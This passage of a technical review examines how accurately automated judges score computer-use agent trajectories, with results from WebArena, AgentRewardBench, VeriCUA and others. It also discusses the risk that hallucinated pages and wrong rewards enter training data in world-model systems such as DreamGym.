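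The rules more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting trajectories that had succeeded. On WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of ordinary websites, one question asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that named Acadia National Park, and the rule rejected it because the answer had to be the name alone. The published percentages imply that about 55 (24%) of the 229 WebArena trajectories that the rules rejected were successes.

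In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 23 rejected WebArena trajectories from the same collection and found that five (22%) had succeeded, a similar share. They found no wrong rejections among 24 trajectories from WorkArena, whose rules check the records in a business application. In AgentRewardBench, the WorkArena rules had 100% precision and 91.9% recall. So fixed rules can work well when they check a stored record, and much of their weakness seems to come from matching free text.

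Experts can also disagree about whether an agent succeeded. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 trajectories that the AgentRewardBench experts had labelled successful, and judged 8 of them to be failures. The judges' precision would be even lower by that stricter standard.

### Why precision matters most for filtered fine-tuning

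In filtered fine-tuning, an accepted failure becomes a demonstration, while a rejected success only means making another attempt. With GPT-4o as the judge, 30% of the demonstrations would be failures. A judge can let in this many without being very lenient. Only about 27% of the test trajectories succeeded, so the precision of 69.8% means GPT-4o accepted about 13% of failures. If an agent succeeded in only 10% of attempts and the judge's error rates stayed the same, failures would make up 59% of the accepted data.

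Precision matters less when judges are used to rank agents. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods with five language models on 931 labelled phone trajectories. A judge's precision did not correlate with how well it ranked agents, while its F1, which combines precision and recall, had a correlation of 0.90. The judges' benchmark scores also predicted how well agents did after on-policy reinforcement learning with rewards from those judges. This fits the earlier finding that GRPO can suffer from both false positives and false negatives.

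### Newer judges are often stricter

In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), newer generative judges reached 77% to 89% precision on AgentRewardBench trajectories, but their recall was only 35% to 65%. Kev-4B, a small model that outputs probabilities without writing an explanation, had 65.3% precision and 88.0% recall at a cut-off of 0.5. A higher cut-off would probably raise its precision.

Rosset and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they replaced the language model in an existing judge, WebVoyager. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 cut the share of failures it accepted from 45% to 10%, but raised the share of successes it rejected from 24% to 44%. Their own judge, the Universal Verifier, writes its criteria before it receives the trajectory, then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. On the 140 trajectories they used to develop it, it accepted 1% of failures and rejected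 32% of successes. On a second set of 106, which is a fairer test and was labelled by outside annotators, it accepted 8% of failures and rejected 31% of successes.

The wrong-size shirt is a harder test, because the agent does a sensible task that is not quite the requested one. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) includes 850 such failures, made by recording people doing two closely related tasks and swapping the instructions. The benchmark also has 523 successes, and a typical recording has about 120 steps. On the 528 hardest items, the best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording, accepted 71.8% of successes and rejected 90.0% of failures. Qwen 3.6 27B, which received the whole recording at once, accepted 93.8% of successes but rejected only 61.5% of failures. Qwen would therefore let nearly four times as many of these failures into a training set as GPT-5.5.

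### Training on imagined pages in DreamGym

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, which uses one language model as both the world model and the judge. After each action, the model reasons in writing about what the action would do, then produces the next page, as a short list of elements, and a reward, which is 1 at the last step of a completed task and 0 otherwise.

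Three inputs help keep the predictions consistent: the history of the rollout, the instruction, and a few similar transitions from a store of past experience. The store begins with real recordings and grows as the agent trains, so its examples stay close to the agent's current behaviour. However, the store could keep a hallucinated page and later supply it as an example.

DreamGym also creates new tasks by varying those on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because such tasks are usually the most instructive. But a task on which the model assigns rewards at random would also show a mix of successes and failures, so it would look just as promising.

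The next table gives success rates averaged over three language models used as agents. WebShop is a simulated online shop, ALFWorld is a set of household tasks described in text, and WebArena-Lite is a selection of 165 WebArena tasks.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded demonstrations | 33.3% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| GRPO in the original environment, 80,000 steps | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
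| GRPO in DreamGym | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| GRPO in DreamGym, then 5,000 steps in the original | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

On WebShop, agents trained in DreamGym did about as well as agents trained in the real environment, and they did much better after a short period of further training there. Training in DreamGym required no new real interaction, but its world model had already learned from thousands of recorded trajectories.

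The WebArena result is harder to interpret. The average gain amounts to about nine more tasks out of 165, and the comparison method worked under poor conditions. The team could run only four sessions at a time and had to restart the servers by hand, and WebArena's rules misjudged some of the training attempts. (One passage of the paper puts DreamGym's success on WebArena above 30%, but the individual results range from 9.1% to 14.5%.)

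One ablation comes close to measuring the effect of hallucination. Without the written reasoning, success fell from 63.9% to 55.8% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena. GPT-4o rated 100 sampled trajectories and found more hallucination without the reasoning and less consistency without the history. But removing the reasoning also made the pages less informative, which could explain the lower success. The ratings also come from a single model and were not based on a comparison with what the real site would have returned. Chen and colleagues don't report how often DreamGym rewarded a rollout that would have failed on the site, so they did not measure how errors spread into the agent.

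They do derive a limit on how far an agent's expected reward in DreamGym can differ from its expected reward in reality:

difference ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + 2γ R_max ε_P / (1 − γ)²

Here ε_R is the largest error in any reward, ε_P is the largest error in the probabilities of the next page, R_max is the largest reward for one step, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and both errors at 0.01, the first term is 0.1 and the second is 1.8. An error in predicting the next page counts for more because it affects everything that follows. A task in DreamGym earns a total reward of at most 1, so a combined limit of 1.9 guarantees nothing. Chen and colleagues state that both errors can be very small in practice but give no measurement of either.

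### Later systems mostly report final success

*WM-R1* (2026) trained phone agents with GRPO entirely inside a world model that predicts screenshots. Its agents did better than GRPO baselines at two model sizes. *Imagine to Act* (Ning, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used supervised fine-tuning on imagined screens alone. On AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in real phone apps, success rose from 22.6% to 31.6% for its smallest agent and from 39.4% to 43.8% for its largest. On a harder set of recorded tasks, however, the largest agent chose the correct next step 57.9% of the time, down from 61.6%.

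In this system, a language model first plans the task and describes each screen, and an image-editing model then draws the screens. If the plan is wrong about how the app works, the screens will be wrong even if they are drawn perfectly. A vision-language model removes steps where it can't confidently predict the intended next action. This filter catches garbled screens, but a false order confirmation could pass easily because the next action is obvious.

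These gains in final success don't show how many hallucinated pages or wrong verdicts entered the training data, or what the agents learned from them. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes "hallucination drift", where predictions get worse as the agent reaches unfamiliar situations, a problem robot policies also face. It also describes Simia-RL, in which one language model both simulates the environment and calculates the reward. If that model wrongly simulates a confirmed order, it is likely to reward the agent for it as well.

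### What software makes easier to check

Software is usually easier to reset than a robot's workspace, because a program can restore a copy of a website or a phone from a snapshot, while a person often has to put the robot's objects back. Resetting software still takes servers and engineering, as the WebArena experiments show. An order placed on a live website may be impossible to undo.

Software can also store a record of the outcome, which a judge may need because the screen doesn't always show the outcome. For example, an edited document may look the same whether or not the agent saved it. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a judge that can inspect the screen, files and databases after an attempt, and can decline to decide. They compared it with a vision-language judge that receives only observations from the attempt.

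| Environment | Precision, ordinary judge | Precision, VeriCUA | Failures accepted, ordinary judge | Failures accepted, VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 79.3% | 90.6% | 15.4% | 7.7% |
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 68.2% | 80.3% | 27.9% | 13.9% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 42.9% | 77.4% | 24.8% | 5.4% |

VeriCUA left 18% to 30% of attempts undecided, but filtered fine-tuning can discard these. On AndroidWorld, letting VeriCUA read files and databases as well as the screen raised recall but did not change the number of false positives. The stored data therefore mainly confirmed successes that the screen left in doubt. Access to stored data isn't enough on its own. Automatically written checking programs, which also have this access, accepted 16.9% of failures on AndroidWorld, slightly more than the ordinary judge did. Sun and colleagues note that such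 programs can check the wrong place.

An imagined rollout has no database to inspect, because the world model predicts only what the agent would see. Researchers could instead restore a copy of the real site to the same starting state and replay the agent's actions there. In the shirt example, the copy's database would contain no order. If the agent had clicked a button that existed only on a predicted page, the replay would stop there and expose the hallucination. Researchers could replay a random sample of accepted rollouts to estimate the share of false successes. This works only where such a copy exists, and in that case the agent could also practise on the copy.
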